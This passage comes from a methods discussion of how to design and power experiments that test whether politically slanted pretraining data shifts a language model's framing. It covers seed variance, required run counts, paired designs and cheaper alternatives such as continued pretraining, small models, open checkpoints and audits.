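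Models with similar overall scores can also behave differently. In the runs van der Wal and colleagues studied, total accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but copies of a model agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5. Gender-bias scores varied widely, and they suspect this came from poor tests rather than real differences in bias. Better questions may therefore reduce some of the variation that a study attributes to seeds.

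**How many runs?** Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for a 90% chance of detecting a difference:

runs per corpus ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × standard deviation / difference)²

With the measured standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs per dataset. With the worked example's invented standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 3-point effect of slant would take about 10. The 4.4-point estimate comes from three runs, so the true value could be anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. The researchers in the worked example could pool all nine runs, which would put their standard deviation between about 1.3 and 4.4 points.

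Using the same random seeds for each corpus may cancel some of the random variation between training runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three copies of a baseline model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Training them first on an artificial language raised those scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the scores did.

Using the same seed for both runs may not work as well for a curated corpus, because a small disturbance can send training down a different path. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting weights, the order of the data, or both. Varying either alone produced 88% to 93% as much variation in prediction error as varying both. Replacing 200,000 articles is also a disturbance, so two runs with the same seed may have little random variation in common.

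Pairing also has a statistical drawback. With three pairs, it raises the multiplier for the 95% interval from 2.78 to 4.30. In the worked example, pairing would narrow the interval only if the differences within seeds had a standard deviation below about 1.8 points. That standard deviation would be 2.8 if the runs in each pair were unrelated. The researchers should choose between the paired and unpaired analyses when they register the study, before they can see which gives the narrower interval.

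Pretraining once and repeating only the post-training takes far less compute than repeating both, but it can miss differences caused by the pretraining seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) pretrained BERT, an early language model, with several seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times. The standard deviation of the copies' average gender-bias scores was 0.11, compared with the roughly 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

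Comparing single pretraining runs can also make the effect of mixing data look larger than it is. Yahia and colleagues compared one model per data recipe and found that a mixture with 75% of its text from one corpus had a higher stereotype score (63.5%) than models trained only on that corpus (61.9%) or only on the other (61.0%). On the same test, scores from ten seeds of a smaller model had a standard deviation of 0.84 points, which implies that the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The 1.6-point gap between the mixture and the higher-scoring corpus could easily be due to chance.

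### Cheaper designs and what they can establish

Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so nine would take about 180,000 hours, and their models were small by current standards. Researchers without that budget can use a reduced design, provided they also reduce the claim:

| Design | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on all three corpora | Adding this slant late in training shifts this model's framing by this amount |
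| Small models pretrained from scratch | The slant shifts framing in models of this size |
| Open checkpoints from one model | The framing appeared between these two checkpoints |
| Open models that differ only in their corpus | This change of corpus altered the framing |
| Audits alone | This product used the frame in this share of answers, on these dates and with these prompts |

**Continued pretraining** keeps most of the full design. The untouched arm should receive the same amount of extra training on ordinary text, because otherwise the extra training itself could explain a difference between the arms. Mixing in some of the original data also helps keep the model from forgetting what it knew. In the late-stage version of their experiment, Tice and colleagues used 500 million tokens of new text and 500 million from the previous stage. The total is a small fraction of the 550 billion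 tokens in a full run, so it becomes practical to train with several seeds. But the new text comes last, as in the experiment by Waight and colleagues, and probably has more influence as a result, so the shift can't be taken as the effect the same text would have if spread through a whole corpus.

**Small models** let researchers run a real test of pretraining from the start, but they may write too poorly for their framing to be judged. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations, one that opens with growth and one that opens with costs. This may also reduce noise. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of small models trained on many data recipes, reports that scoring the probability of the correct answer rather than whether the model picked it separated the recipes better or reduced noise on many tasks. To argue that a result applies to larger models, researchers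 need to repeat it at several sizes and show a steady trend.

**Open checkpoints** require no new training. The *DataDecide* models are particularly useful because they differ in their training data but not in their training settings. One set was trained on versions of the Dolma corpus with individual sources removed, including Reddit, which Brookings researchers named as a likely source of chatbots' liberal lean. Yahia and colleagues used that set to study stereotypes and found that removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on two tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Researchers could ask the same models political questions. If the answers differed between models trained with and without Reddit, that would be evidence that Reddit text affects them, but not that its political slant does, since Reddit also differs from the rest of the corpus in tone and topic.

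If only one run is available, the variation among its last few checkpoints gives a rough estimate of the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that this variation correlated closely with the variation from different starting weights (R² of 0.82) and different data orders (0.86). Researchers can use the estimate to identify tests that are too noisy to use, but it can't reveal an error from early in the run, because all the later checkpoints would share it.

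Audits alone can show that a product's framing changed, but not which part of its development changed it. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions judge political figures, and notes that a model's region affects its training data, supported languages and moderation rules, which outsiders can't easily separate. If a company keeps its previous model available without a system prompt, auditors can measure how much of a change remains without the prompt. They still couldn't tell whether new documents or new post-training caused the remaining change.
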